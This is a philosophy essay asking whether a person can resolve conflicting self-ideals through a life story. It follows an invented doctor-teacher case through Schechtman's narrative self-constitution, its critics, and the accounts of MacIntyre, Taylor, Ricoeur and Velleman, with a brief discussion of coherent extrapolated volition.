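# Can a life story settle inner conflict? Narrative self-constitution and its critics

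## Rival self-ideals and what a life story is

Narrative self-constitution is the view that a person makes her own identity by understanding her life as a story and acting from that understanding. Identity here means what someone cares about and stands for, which is in doubt during an identity crisis, rather than what makes an adult the same individual as the child she once was. Philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Marya Schechtman have defended versions of the view since the 1980s, and some defenders add that a life story can hold together commitments that pull a person in opposite directions. Galen Strawson denies that all people live their lives as stories or that they ought to. The dispute matters in practice because relatives, doctors and now the designers of AI systems sometimes have to work out what a person would want on reflection, and there is no single answer for someone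 who sincerely wishes to be two different people.

In an invented case, Nadia is 41 and left her village at 18 to study medicine. She has been a hospital doctor for fifteen years and has taught at the village school for six summers. She wishes she were the doctor who never leaves her post, and also the teacher who went home. Both wishes are lasting, but she cannot fully be both because the ward and the school each need someone all winter.

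### Two ideals, both her own

Each of Nadia's wishes contains a self-ideal, a picture of the person someone sincerely wishes to be. Her head of department may want her to be a doctor who never leaves, and her mother may want her to come home, but other people's hopes do not give Nadia a self-ideal unless she shares them.

A self-ideal differs from a practical identity, Christine Korsgaard's term for a description under which a person values herself and finds her actions worth doing. Parent, friend, believer and surgeon can all be practical identities, and each supplies reasons. Someone who values herself as a parent, for example, has a reason to be home before bedtime. As van Gils (2019) points out in *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, a practical identity is also something to live up to, because a person who commits herself to one then tries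 to make it true of herself. This distinguishes a practical identity from a social role. A waitress may be hospitable only until her shift ends, whereas someone who understands herself as a hospitable person stays hospitable afterwards and would feel it as a loss if she no longer could.

Nadia already has the practical identities of doctor and teacher. She acts on one for most of the year and on the other for some weeks each summer. Her self-ideals are those two identities lived out in full. Other people have an ideal but not yet the matching identity, like an accountant who longs to be a painter but has never bought a brush. An adviser might reasonably tell him to buy one and try painting. Nadia is past that stage because she has acted on both identities for years.

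Her condition is ambivalence, a standing conflict between commitments that a person holds as her own. Ventham and Coninx, in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, start from a stricter definition by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. It requires that the opposed tendencies conflict by their nature, not through circumstance, and that both belong to the person's own will. Cravings for pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet fail the first requirement, since a bigger cone would satisfy both.

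Nadia plainly meets the condition about her own will. It is less clear whether her ideals conflict by nature. If the village had a hospital, she could be a doctor there and teach next door, which suggests that the conflict is largely due to geography. On the other hand, nobody can be both the doctor who never left and the teacher who went home, wherever the hospitals are. Ventham and Coninx's main example has the same problem. Aoife, an academic, must move to Italy to advance in her field and wants just as deeply to stay near her family, friends and partner. They call the two desires unavoidably exclusive, yet a good institute in her home town would reconcile them. Nobody can be in two places at once or do everything in one lifetime, so a definition that excluded conflicts of time and place would exclude most of the hard ones. The looser definition suits Nadia better. It keeps the feature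 that Justin Coates, another philosopher whom Ventham and Coninx discuss, considers central, namely that she gives up something that matters deeply to her however she resolves the conflict.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Frankfurt called ambivalence an illness of the will. Ventham and Coninx reply that both of Aoife's possible lives are valuable, so if she felt no pull towards one of them, she would be missing something. Ambivalence is common. In *Emotional Self-Dissonance*, Ratcliffe (2026) argues that tensions within what a person cares about are inevitable, because a life contains projects, habits, roles and relationships that change at different speeds and become prominent in different settings. Some tensions begin when an event, such as a bereavement, upsets an orderly life. Others exist beforehand and make an event's meaning ambiguous from the moment it happens. If the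 hospital offered Nadia the headship of her department, she would feel proud but also feel that she was losing another possibility.

### Neither weakness nor ignorance

Nadia does not lack the willpower to go home, though an impatient friend might tell her she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's definition, on which a person acts weakly when she does one thing intentionally, believes that she is free to do another, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. For example, a teacher stays on the sofa in front of the television while judging that it is time to mark the essays. Some philosophers, from Plato's Socrates to R. M. Hare, have denied that anyone ever does this with full freedom and a sincere judgment. Nadia's case does not depend on whether they are right, because when she returns to the ward in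 September she has not reached an overall judgment that she could be acting against.

Richard Holton drew attention to another failing, giving up one's resolutions too readily, which *What in the world is weakness of will?* distinguishes from acting against one's best judgment. If Nadia had resolved at 30 to move home within five years and then postponed the move every spring, she would have been weak-willed in Holton's sense. But she never made that resolution, and to make it she would already have had to choose.

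She isn't simply short of facts either. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. There is a good sense in which Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. One fact can settle which box he wants because he has one aim and is mistaken only about how to reach it.

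Nadia does lack some facts. She has never taught through a winter, and a full year in the village might disappoint her, perhaps so badly that the ideal no longer attracted her. In that case, ignorance was part of the trouble after all. But if the ideal still attracted her, she could have a complete forecast of both lives, know what she would lose in each, and still have to decide which loss to accept.

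Van Gils distinguishes deliberating about what to do from deliberating about who to be, and notes that a person can finish one without finishing the other. Nadia, for example, can accept next month's night shifts without hesitation and be just as torn as before.

### Value extrapolation

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want if she knew more, reasoned better and were more as she wishes to be. An observer does the simplest form of it when he concludes that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed applying such a procedure to humanity as a whole to set the aim of a future superintelligent AI. Friends do a modest version when they fetch what someone was after instead of what she asked for, though Yudkowsky thinks they should stop where she would no longer readily agree. More knowledge would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Greater self-control, which Arbital's *Coherent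 extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes in its restatement of the proposal, would get the teacher off the sofa. The condition about who a person wishes to be deals with desires that she disowns. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An extrapolation of what Fred wants leaves out the murder. All of this assumes that a person's wishes about who to be don't conflict, but Nadia's do. She would want to stay on the ward if she were more like the doctor she wishes to be, and to pack if she were more like the teacher. Until someone adds a rule for choosing between the ideals, the procedure has no defined result for her, however much computing power or psychological insight goes into it.

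Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. He uses "spread" for cases in which nobody can predict what the extrapolated person would want, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as with someone who would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. He remarks that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect "hundreds or millions" of other decisions. This seems plausible for Nadia, since where she lives, whom she sees and what she studies in the evenings all depend on it. He also thinks that the wish to be better can reduce the spread. Someone who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if he were a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. So reflection might show Nadia a life that she prefers to both of hers, or gradually lead her to give up one ideal, but it might equally leave her with both.

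### A list, a chronicle and a story

One candidate for the missing rule is the story of her life so far. Whether it can serve as the rule depends on what a story is, and a record of what happened to someone is not yet a story. In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) borrows the philosopher Noël Carroll's division between annals, which put events in order of time; chronicles, which do the same for events that concern a single subject; and narratives, which also connect the events. Here is a list of events in the form of annals.

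- 2003: The river floods the lower fields. Nadia leaves to study medicine.
- 2011: The hospital opens a new wing. Nadia starts work there as a doctor.
- 2021: The village school loses a teacher. Nadia teaches there for the summer.
- 2026: The village gets a new road. Nadia teaches at the school for a sixth summer.

The chronicle drops the river and the road and keeps to Nadia:

> Nadia left the village at 18 and studied medicine. She has been a hospital doctor since she was 26, and she has taught at the village school every summer since she was 36.

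And here is a story:

> Nadia left the village because she thought it had nothing more to teach her. She became a doctor in the city, and for ten years she was too busy to miss anything. Then the village school was short a teacher, so she went back to help and found the work she had left home to look for. She has returned every summer since, and next year she will stay.

A story selects events, connects them and gives them an ending, none of which the chronicler did. The storyteller reduces fifteen years of patients to half a sentence. He connects events with a "because" in the opening line and a discovery in the middle that the chronicle does not mention. He also supplies an ending, which in Nadia's case has not happened.

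Theorists disagree about which of these matters most. E. M. Forster's example emphasises connection. That the king died and then the queen died is only a sequence, but it becomes a plot if the queen dies of grief. Carroll likewise thinks that the earlier events in a narrative must be causes of the later ones, in the sense of being necessary for them in the circumstances. Velleman doubts that causes are enough to bring a story to a close, because causes and effects can follow one another for ever without reaching a conclusion. On the view he builds on, the treasure organises *Treasure Island*, because the reader understands each episode as a help or a hindrance to finding it. Velleman adds that an ending concludes a tale by resolving the feelings that its beginning aroused. He doubts that causes are even needed for this, and cites Aristotle's anecdote of a murderer killed by a falling statue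 of his victim, which makes a good story even if the death was pure accident.

If Carroll is right, someone can check Nadia's story against the facts by finding out whether boredom drove her away at 18 and whether teaching gave her something that medicine had not. If Velleman is right, a story about her could feel complete to everyone who heard it, including Nadia, even if its parts had no causal bearing on one another. That should worry anyone who hopes to learn from a story what she ought to do. The theorist of history Hayden White gives another reason for caution. He argues that historians who turn a record into a narrative impose a plot and closure on open-ended events because they want to find moral meaning in them.

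The chronicle of Nadia's life also fits a story in which she left home to become someone strangers could rely on. In this story, the summers at the school rested her and reminded her who she was working for, and she went back to the ward each September more sure that she belonged there.

So the claim that people can settle inner conflict through their life stories raises two questions. The first is whether a story can unify Nadia's commitments, so that doctor and teacher become parts of one life and she can act without feeling that she betrays herself. Van Gils uses the name Unification Ideal for the demand that a person make her conflicting practical identities into a harmonious whole, and doubts that people must always strive for it. Even someone who accepts the demand must still choose how to meet it, as van Gils shows with Juliet, who is both Romeo's lover and a Capulet. Juliet could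 achieve unity by putting either her love or her family first, and the demand for unity gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. Nadia could likewise build a unified life around medicine or around teaching. The second question is whether the more coherent of her two stories, the one whose parts better explain one another and better fit the facts, shows which ideal should win.

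## How telling a life story is said to make a self

Nadia's two stories can settle her conflict only if a life story does more than describe her, because a description would leave her torn between the ward and the school. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that a life story helps to make a person who she is. Many later writers on narrative self-constitution build on that book or try to repair it, and Schechtman has since changed several parts of the theory.

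### Two ways to ask "Who am I?"

A man with amnesia who asks "Who am I?" wants to learn his name and his past. A confused adolescent may know both and still ask, because she wants to find out what she stands for. Schechtman thinks philosophers of personal identity had concentrated on the amnesiac's question of what makes a person at one time the same individual as a person at another, which she calls the reidentification question. The adolescent wants to know which beliefs, values, desires and other features make her the person she is, which Schechtman calls the characterization question. Nadia is in the adolescent's position. Nobody doubts that the 41-year-old doctor is the girl who left the village at 18, and proving it would not help her decide where to live.

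Bayne (2000), in a review of Schechtman's book, took the characterization question to be about ownership. What someone does in a fit of rage or under hypnosis may be hers only in a superficial sense, unlike what she does when she is herself. Bayne found this distinction appealing but thought Schechtman had left it vague. If a person's real traits are those she normally acts on, it is hard to see how anyone could live a whole life denying her identity, yet Schechtman seems to allow this when she discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*.

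Philosophers commonly tie four things to personal identity: survival, moral responsibility, compensation and people's special concern for their own future. Schechtman argues that all four depend on characterization and that reidentification has no important bearing on them. Bayne also objected to this claim, arguing that reidentification is still necessary. If a colleague wrote a fatal prescription, Nadia is not to blame for it, however central medicine is to her story. If she wrote it herself, it may matter whether the mistake was typical of her or came after thirty hours without sleep. Bayne seems to be right, and his correction limits Schechtman's theory to explaining how far an act reflects the person who did it.

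### What makes a trait a person's own

Schechtman holds that a trait, action or experience belongs to a person because she includes it in her self-narrative, the account of who she is and how she became that way, through which she understands her life. It is not enough for it to occur in her life or for other people to ascribe it to her. Leuenberger, in *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self*, gives the example of a woman who tells a friend that her aggressive outbursts weren't really her, because a tumour caused them. By leaving the outbursts out of her account of her character, she helps decide what her character is.

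A life story can include some things more fully than others. According to *Narrative Self-Constitution*, a book chapter that surveys the theory and its critics, Schechtman compares self-narration to cooking rather than compiling. Each ingredient takes on flavour from the others, and some are much more prominent. Nadia's summers at the school are a discovery in the homecoming story but only a rest in the story in which she stays on the ward, so the homecoming story makes teaching more fully hers. If Schechtman is right, Nadia cannot choose between the stories by first measuring how deeply each commitment belongs to her, because that depth depends partly on the story.

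A person also has to enact her story. She cannot keep a trait in it if she never acts on the trait and has no intelligible reason for failing to. An accountant who longs to be a painter but has never bought a brush can include the longing in his story, but he cannot make himself a painter by describing himself as one.

None of this requires people to recite their lives to themselves. Schechtman describes a self-narrative as "the lens through which we filter our experiences and plan for actions", and people can use a lens without looking at it. Leuenberger's example is a woman winning a marathon. She may not think about her months of training as she crosses the line, but her awareness of them makes the moment a victory rather than merely the end of a run. In a later interview, *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman gives the example of writing her answers. She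 sits down to write them as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing work that matters to her and may have consequences, rather than just as someone at a computer. She argues that this background ordering lets people experience themselves as continuing through time, and so make promises, accept blame and expect others to do the same.

Other people also shape the story. Each culture supplies master narratives, stock life stories that people use as templates, and those around a person must be able to recognise her account of herself, at least roughly. A trans man who thinks of himself as his child's father will find that story harder to live by if his neighbours and the law do not accept it.

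### Two limits on the story

Schechtman places two constraints on the narratives that can make an identity. Without them, if including a trait in a story makes it one's own, it seems anyone could become brave or blameless by saying so.

The articulation constraint requires the narrator to be able to explain why she acts, believes and feels as she does. She must be able to account for a particular act or feeling when the occasion calls for it, but she need not be able to recount her whole life. Schechtman's reason is that people who cannot connect their actions with the rest of their lives do not know which motives they are acting from, and so cannot act fully as responsible agents. Nadia meets the constraint because, if the hospital asks why she spends every summer teaching, she can describe the vacancy of 2021 and what happened when she filled it.

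Schechtman's example of a failure is a man who treats his brother with hostility without knowing it. She does not ignore the hostility, because it influences him, but she counts it as less a part of his identity than the things he can explain. The marathon runner is not thinking about her training as she crosses the line, but she could talk about it if asked, whereas the man could not explain his hostility even if his brother confronted him.

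Mackenzie and Poltera (2010), in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy*, think Schechtman is too strict here. They agree that the man does not govern his hostility, since he cannot reflect on it, but they still regard it as central to who he is. This is persuasive, because his brother might well name the hostility as the most characteristic thing about him. Being able to explain oneself seems more necessary for governing a trait than for having it.

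The reality constraint requires a self-narrative to fit the basic facts about the world, including the narrator's body and what she has done. The justification is again practical, since people work, talk and make arrangements with one another in a shared world, and someone who is badly wrong about it cannot do these things properly. Small errors of memory are harmless if she would correct them once somebody pointed them out. An optimistic outlook is harmless too, since every life story involves interpretation.

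Schechtman excludes gross mistakes that persist after correction, such as the belief that one is immortal or the delusion that one is under surveillance. Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, has at times believed that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. Under Schechtman's constraint, that belief does not make her a killer in any sense, however vivid it is.

The constraint has to concern facts about the world. If it required the narrator to be right about who she is, the theory would assume what it set out to explain. But Bayne can then fairly ask how a self-narrative can be wrong about a person unless something other than narrative fixes part of her identity. Schechtman largely concedes the point, saying in the interview that people process raw materials they did not choose and that the element of construction in her view is "a very small one".

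Both of Nadia's stories could meet the constraints. The homecoming story opens with her leaving the village because she thought it had nothing more to teach her. If letters from 2003 showed that she had left in tears and for a different reason, she would have to rewrite that opening, but she could keep the discovery of teaching and the return. The constraints rule out some stories but do not rank the ones that remain, unless coherence can do that.

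### How much coherence, and of what kind

Schechtman also requires that each part of a self-narrative help make sense of the others. She accepts that nobody achieves perfect intelligibility but asks for a "high degree" of it. Her defenders say a coherent story lets people see how their past selves became their present ones, which gives them a stake in their own future. It also lets them keep up friendships and projects that are valuable partly because they last, and ask which of their motives they endorse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover compared making decisions without an inner story to steering at sea without a map or compass.

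Christman (2004), in *Narrative Unity as a Condition of Personhood*, denies that being a person requires a unified narrative. He thinks lives are too untidy to have causal unity, in which earlier events bring about later ones in an orderly sequence. Nadia's life supports him, since nothing she had done made the village school lose a teacher. He thinks lives also lack teleological unity, in which events lead towards a goal as they do in a plot. Nadia, for example, has two goals that point in different directions.

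Narrative unity might also be thematic. Christman considers this too much to ask of many people, although a loose enough theme is easy to find. A friend could say that Nadia's theme is being useful, which covers both the ward and the school, but that theme would also fit most nurses and bus drivers. Defenders can weaken the claim further and say that narrative unity is only the capacity to interpret one's own life. Christman then doubts that the word "narrative" adds anything. He requires only that a person can reflect on events and make enough sense of them for a consistent character to show through. He argues that people living under oppression can do this even when others cannot read their lives as tidy stories.

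Walker (2019) responds that Christman has treated two kinds of unity as one. In what Walker calls bottom-up unification, a person's actions and her picture of herself shape each other, which tends to make her a fairly consistent agent. People also unify their lives from the top down, by interpreting them, and can do so even where their conduct is inconsistent. A religious convert may repudiate almost everything he used to do. He has changed too much to be consistent, but he can still explain how he came to convert and understand his earlier and later beliefs in light of each other.

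Walker's distinction is useful, though her defence works partly because she requires a narrative only to connect events so that they make sense together. Christman could accept nearly all of that and still wonder why anyone should call it a story. The distinction separates two things Nadia might hope for. A single account of how the ward and the school both came to matter might help her understand herself, but it would not by itself settle where she should spend the winter.

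Another criticism concerns how much harmony anyone can have. Diana Meyers points out that everyone has several social identities, such as class, gender and ethnicity, which sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes conflict. She thinks the image of a homogeneous self distorts this. Coherence still matters to her, because she holds that a person who can't decide what she really wants cannot be true to herself. But on her view, intelligibility comes from an effort that never ends and has to begin by admitting the conflicts. Mackenzie and Poltera likewise ask only for a "relatively integrated" narrative.

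Incoherence can also be limited to part of a life. A woman whose sexuality conflicts with a faith central to her family may be deeply divided about both but settled in her work. More coherence is not always better. When a test reveals a disease that has caused no symptoms, the patient may try to reconcile the diagnosis with having felt well. Mary Walker and Wendy Rogers suggest that some patients do this by reinterpreting their bodily experience, and become anxious or start to distrust their bodies.

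Much of the dispute depends on whether a conflict counts as incoherence, and it doesn't have to. Nadia can explain why she is proud of the ward, why the school draws her back and why she cannot have both, so her story is highly intelligible even though her conflict remains. If Schechtman's "high degree" is a degree of intelligibility, Nadia already meets the standard, and it gives her no reason to abandon either ideal. If it means harmony between a person's commitments, Meyers is right that the standard requires something few people have, and Schechtman would need to show why they need it.

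Schechtman later relaxed her theory. In *Stories, Lives, and Basic Survival* (2007), written partly in reply to Strawson, she separated a person-narrative from a self-narrative. To have a person-narrative, someone must recognise that her past actions affect her present rights and responsibilities, and that the present will affect her future. She need not feel close to her past. A self-narrative requires more, because it includes only the parts of her past and future that she identifies with emotionally. One person may therefore have a succession of self-narratives. Nadia at 41 might feel nothing in common with the girl who left home, but she would still owe any money the girl had borrowed.

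Schechtman thinks it is usually better for the two narratives to coincide, because a person who inherits obligations from a past she feels no connection with is likely to feel alienated. Mackenzie and Poltera object that she seems to treat the present self as a unity. People can be estranged from their own attachments at a single moment, as Nadia is whenever she longs for the school during a ward round. In *The narrative self* (2011), Schechtman still held that the self constitutes itself in narrative, but no longer held that the narrative needs an overarching theme.

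### Can a story keep someone in existence?

Schechtman was mainly interested in characterization, but in some passages of her 1996 book she went further. She wrote that forming an identity-constituting narrative creates a single subject of experience that extends through time. She also presented her view as a rival to two theories of how people persist, one based on psychological continuity and the other on their being living organisms. Olson and Witt (2019), in *Narrative and persistence*, ask what would follow if stories made people persist.

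They begin with a simple version of the claim. Suppose x is a person at time t and y exists at another time t*. Then x is y if and only if one of them has, at their own time, a self-narrative that identifies them with the other, or a chain of such narratives links the two. The theory needs the chain because identity is transitive. Imagine a woman whose story now begins on her first day at university, although on that day she could have told a story reaching back to when she was a toddler at nursery school. Without the chain, she would be the same person as the student, and the student would be the same person as the toddler, but she would not be the same person as the toddler.

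The simple version fails because it implies that a man who becomes convinced that he is Shakespeare reincarnated, and who understands his whole life in that light, would actually be Shakespeare. Schechtman's reality constraint cannot rule this out without circularity, since whether people can be reincarnated depends on what it takes for them to persist. Olson and Witt therefore add the condition that a person's story may include only events she remembers from the inside. This rules out the Shakespeare case, because nobody alive can remember his experiences, but it also has strange results.

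Few people remember anything from before the age of two. If the life story that makes a self has to rest on memories, a person whose earliest memory is from age two did not exist before then, and the baby her parents brought home was somebody else. A child who died at eighteen months would also never have been on the way to becoming a person.

The theory also contradicts itself. Olson and Witt imagine Sigmund, whose first self-narratives date from 1860 and reach back one year, which implies that he began to exist in 1859. As an adult he develops stories that reach back a year further, which implies that he began in 1858. He cannot have begun in both years. And if the date depends on which stories he tells later, his storytelling as an adult helps cause his own beginning years earlier.

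Olson and Witt try several repairs to the theory. If other people's stories count as well, a parent's account can cover infancy, but parents and friends may disagree about when someone began to exist, and nothing settles who is right. If narrative is sufficient but not necessary for persistence, some other kind of continuity has to explain survival in infancy and late dementia, and it could presumably explain survival through the rest of life too.

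These arguments succeed against the claim that stories make people persist. As Olson and Witt acknowledge, they do not count against the claim that stories help to make people who they are. Rea's *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self* shows how a defender might separate the two claims. On his account, a person is an agent who persists through time, her identities are representations with a narrative structure, and her selves are the characters in them. Nadia the doctor and Nadia the teacher would then be characters in one woman's accounts of herself. If she gave up her work on the ward, she would lose one of her selves, but she would not cease to exist.

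Schechtman had already conceded part of the point. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she distinguishes a moral self from a basic person. A moral self can reason, reflect on her life and answer for what she does, which requires narrative abilities that a basic person need not have. Schechtman says earlier arguments by Olson and others convinced her that people are not fundamentally reasoning, self-conscious agents, since a human being plainly exists before she can reason and may still exist after she loses that ability.

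On Schechtman's new account, the Person Life View, a person is not simply an organism but is biological, psychological and social all at once, and their place among other people is as basic to their survival as their metabolism. She still describes such a life as having a narrative shape, since events in it have different weights and get their meaning from the whole. She admits in the interview that a sonata has these features too, and she has gone back and forth about keeping the word "narrative". She leans towards keeping it because both a story and a life require someone to take up several points of view at once, including those of their past and future selves.

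### Who the theory leaves out

Schechtman's 1996 theory made narrative a condition of full personhood, and some people cannot meet that condition. Lane (2011), in *The Narrative Self-Constitution View*, argues that Schechtman cannot require narrative for personhood. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, focuses on people with psychiatric disabilities. She argues that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the interpretation involved in deciding what is intelligible, so the theory wrongly disqualifies some people's stories and denies many of them full personhood. Schechtman did write that the delusions of people with psychosis diminish their personhood.

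The 2014 change is the best reply to the charge about personhood. Infants and people with advanced dementia are persons in the basic sense, whether or not they can tell a story, because others treat them as persons and give them a place in shared life. Beck and Oyowe, in *Who gets a place in Person-Space?*, describe this as an expansion of personhood to include infants and people with severe mental disabilities. A baby's parents talk and sing to her as someone at the start of a life, and the family of a man with dementia makes decisions about his care in light of a history he can no longer recount. The new boundary may be too generous. *Are there dead persons?* (2020) argues that the Person Life View implies that the dead are persons too, but counts this in the view's favour because people do treat the dead as having moral claims.

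Schechtman says that someone who loses narrative abilities loses moral selfhood, at least in part. She adds that the loss comes in degrees and affects only what others can fairly expect of the person, not the person's claim to respect. A carer, for example, does not hold a patient's insults against him. Leuenberger doubts that this is enough, because words like "self" and "person" carry moral weight however a philosopher defines them. She prefers to treat the self as a cluster of bodily, emotional, social and other dimensions, of which narrative is one. Someone who does not narrate is then a different kind of self, not a lesser one. Schechtman could accept this proposal with little change to her view, since narrative can still play a special role for those who have it.

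Plantikow's complaint about reality is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which beliefs are gross mistakes, and the person who holds them seldom makes the final decision. Mackenzie and Poltera offer a partial remedy. They agree that Saks's belief that she was a mass murderer should not count as part of who she is, but they insist that her having such delusions should. Saks could form an accurate account of herself only once she accepted her illness as part of her life. Their remedy does not help someone who disputes the diagnosis.

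A theory about moral agents survives these objections. In a recent essay, *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman separates two claims that critics often conflate: that a person needs a self-narrative to be a moral agent, and that the content of her narrative determines the truth about her moral character. She rejects the crude form of the second claim, on which people are whoever they think they are, because self-deception is common and any sensible theory must allow for it. The first claim is easier to defend, but it gives Nadia little guidance. She could answer for her life by telling either of her stories, and needing a story is no reason to prefer one.

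## How a plot joins conflicting commitments

Nadia could fit medicine and teaching into one story and still feel that each betrays the other. To join them, a story would have to change how the two commitments relate to each other. It would also have to help her decide what to do, because she cannot spend the winter in two places. Altshuler, in *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, recalls Korsgaard's version of this point, which is that people have conflicting motives but only one body, so they must choose which motives to act on and need reasons they can commit themselves to. Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor, Paul Ricoeur and J. David Velleman each explain how a story could supply such reasons, but they disagree about what the story must include.

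### A life as a search for the good

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) argues that people understand actions by placing them in stories, and that they live these stories before anyone tells them. A man digging in his garden, for example, could be preparing it for winter or pleasing his wife. To know what he is doing, an observer has to know his intention. Understanding that intention requires placing it in both the man's own history and the history of the setting he is acting in, such as a marriage or a household with a garden.

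He extends this to a whole life, which is one life because a single story runs through it from birth to death. Mela (2011), in *MacIntyre on Personal Identity*, traces the idea to the medieval picture of the human being as a traveller. The story is a quest to find out what a good life would be.

In this story, Nadia's commitments are partial answers to that question. On the ward she has learned the value of being someone strangers can rely on, and at the school the value of watching the same children grow up. Her conflict then looks more like a discovery about the good than a fault in her. MacIntyre provisionally concludes that the good life is the life spent seeking the good life, so the quest gives her a reason to choose whatever will help her keep searching well.

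This gives little guidance to someone deciding about a winter, and MacIntyre's theory relies on the virtues for much of the guidance that readers might expect from the plot. In his account of Aristotle, he argues that a person without training in the virtues cannot rationally decide which of her desires to encourage and which to restrain. Such training would help Nadia if one of her ideals came from vanity or fear. It would help much less if she is already honest, brave and patient, because a person with those virtues could live either life.

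Bernard Williams raised a similar difficulty using the example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who had to choose between his art in Polynesia and his family in Copenhagen. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books reports MacIntyre's reply that Gauguin's wife had asked him to leave before he faced the choice. The essay adds that a conflict between good desires does not disprove the existence of a final good, since a virtuous life can take several forms. This seems right, but if several lives qualify as good, Nadia cannot use the idea of a good life to decide which one to live. MacIntyre accepted something close to this in *After Virtue*, where he allowed that a person may face two genuine goods and, whichever she chooses, leave undone something she ought to have done. She can still handle the conflict well or badly, for example by being generous or ungenerous to the people she disappoints.

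Louis Mink, a philosopher of history, doubted that lives have the shape of stories. He thought that beginnings and endings belong to the stories people tell afterwards, and that Columbus discovers America only in such a story. *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (JAGL, 2020) reproduces MacIntyre's answer with comments. MacIntyre argues that people make retrospective judgments in life as much as in art. Andromache could lament her lost hopes before Homer told Hector's story. MacIntyre is also tempted to answer the claim that life has no endings by pointing to death. JAGL adds that people can imagine looking back from the future. Nadia, for example, can imagine herself at 70, remembering what she did at 41. But she can imagine this from either the village or the city, and she might be content in both cases.

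Charles Taylor makes a narrower claim in *Sources of the Self* (1989). People regard some things as worth more than whatever they happen to want, and they cannot help asking how close they are to living up to those things. Because the answer keeps changing, a person who wants to know where she stands must also know which way she is moving, and she can see that only by looking at how she got here. To make sense of what she is doing now, she needs what Taylor calls "a sense of what I have become", and he thinks only a story can provide it.

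For Taylor, a life story combines a person's past with her sense of what matters most. The story presents her commitments as moving her toward that good or away from it, which gives her a reason to take the step that continues an improvement. Taylor thinks she can sometimes justify the step by comparing two positions she has occupied. A woman who has left a bullying partner can see why his behaviour once seemed normal to her, but while she lived with him she could not have explained why leaving would seem right. Her later view explains her earlier one, which is evidence that she has moved in the right direction.

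Nadia has made her move in both directions. Going to the village each June feels like correcting a mistake, and so does returning to the ward each September. Comparing the two gives her no direction unless she already knows which good to measure by, and she doesn't. Schuller (2019), in *The Possibility Conditions of Narrative Identity*, observes that Taylor devotes two pages to the claim and sends readers to other narrative theorists for the rest.

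### Ricoeur's plot

Ricoeur gives the plot itself a larger role. In *Time and Narrative*, published in three volumes from 1983, he adopts Aristotle's idea that a plot imitates an action. He calls arranging scattered events into a single plot "emplotment" and describes the result as a synthesis of unlike things, including motives, accidents and other people's actions.

A plot also joins two kinds of time, as Atkins (2004) explains in *Narrative identity, practical identity and ethical subjectivity*. Calendar time is a succession of moments in a fixed order. Lived time has a past, a present and a future, and can seem to pass slowly or quickly. Saying who someone is requires both. A birth certificate connects them in a small way, because it ties a child with a family and a name to a date that would have passed whether or not she was born. A plot does the same for a whole life. On the calendar,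 the summer of 2021 is one summer among many, but in the story in which Nadia goes home, it is the turning point.

Emplotment deals with conflict by making the disruptive event part of the plot. The village school lost its teacher by chance, and this interrupted Nadia's medical career, which was going well. A storyteller makes the interruption the event that the rest of the story depends on, without having to hide it or pretend that Nadia planned it, so the event that disrupted her career also helps to hold the plot together. Nadia can then see her medical career and her teaching as parts of one development, even though neither caused the other.

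*Oneself as Another* (1992) applies this to the story's main character. Ricoeur distinguishes two ways of being the same over time. Idem-identity is the sameness of an object that an observer can recognise again, which a person has in her body and settled habits. Ipse-identity, which he also calls self-constancy, is sameness that a person brings about herself, above all by keeping her word after her inclinations have changed. A life story connects the two, since its main character has lasting traits but also changes, and still answers for what she promised.

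Nadia's reason to act, then, is that other people are counting on her. If she told the children in August that she would be back, that is a good reason to go back, even if by June she would rather not. She can have this reason without a story about her whole life. But it cannot settle her conflict, because the hospital is counting on her too.

Ricoeur also wrote that because a living person has not reached the end of her life, she can trace several routes through the part she knows and tell several stories about it. Emplotment shows how Nadia could join her commitments, but not that there is only one way to do so. Atkins adds that the person must be able to grasp and endorse the coherence for herself, so it would not be enough for her friends to admire the plot.

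Ricoeur nevertheless thought that people need to gather their lives together. He asked how anyone could give her life as a whole an ethical character except by putting it in narrative form. According to Arca (2018), who defends Ricoeur in *Opaque Selves*, Galen Strawson suspects that this wish comes from a sense of one's own importance.

### Velleman's robot

A promise gives Nadia a reason whether or not she has a story, but Velleman tries to show how the story itself could motivate her. In "The Self as Narrator" (2005, reprinted in *Self to Self*, Velleman 2020), he borrows a robot from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The robot calls itself Gilbert and produces a running account of its adventures. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, the account soon includes being hit. Dennett thought that Gilbert was a fictional character and that a human self is one too.

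Velleman also gives the robot a tendency to make its story and its actions match, both by reporting what it has done and by doing what it has said it will do. Suppose its batteries are low, so one program is steering it to the supply closet, while another is steering it to the library to fetch a book for a professor. If the robot announces that it is going to the library, its tendency to do what it says adds to the library program's pull, and it goes there. If it had announced that it was going to the closet, it would have gone to the closet. As long as neither program is much stronger than the other, either announcement would come true, so the part of the robot that composes the story can decide where it goes.

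That part chooses whichever continuation makes more sense in light of the story so far. If neither does, it adds detail, such as how low the batteries are or how long the professor has been waiting, until one continuation fits better. In Velleman's view, acting for reasons means choosing in this way. He thinks a reason for doing something is a consideration that would make the action intelligible as the next step in the story.

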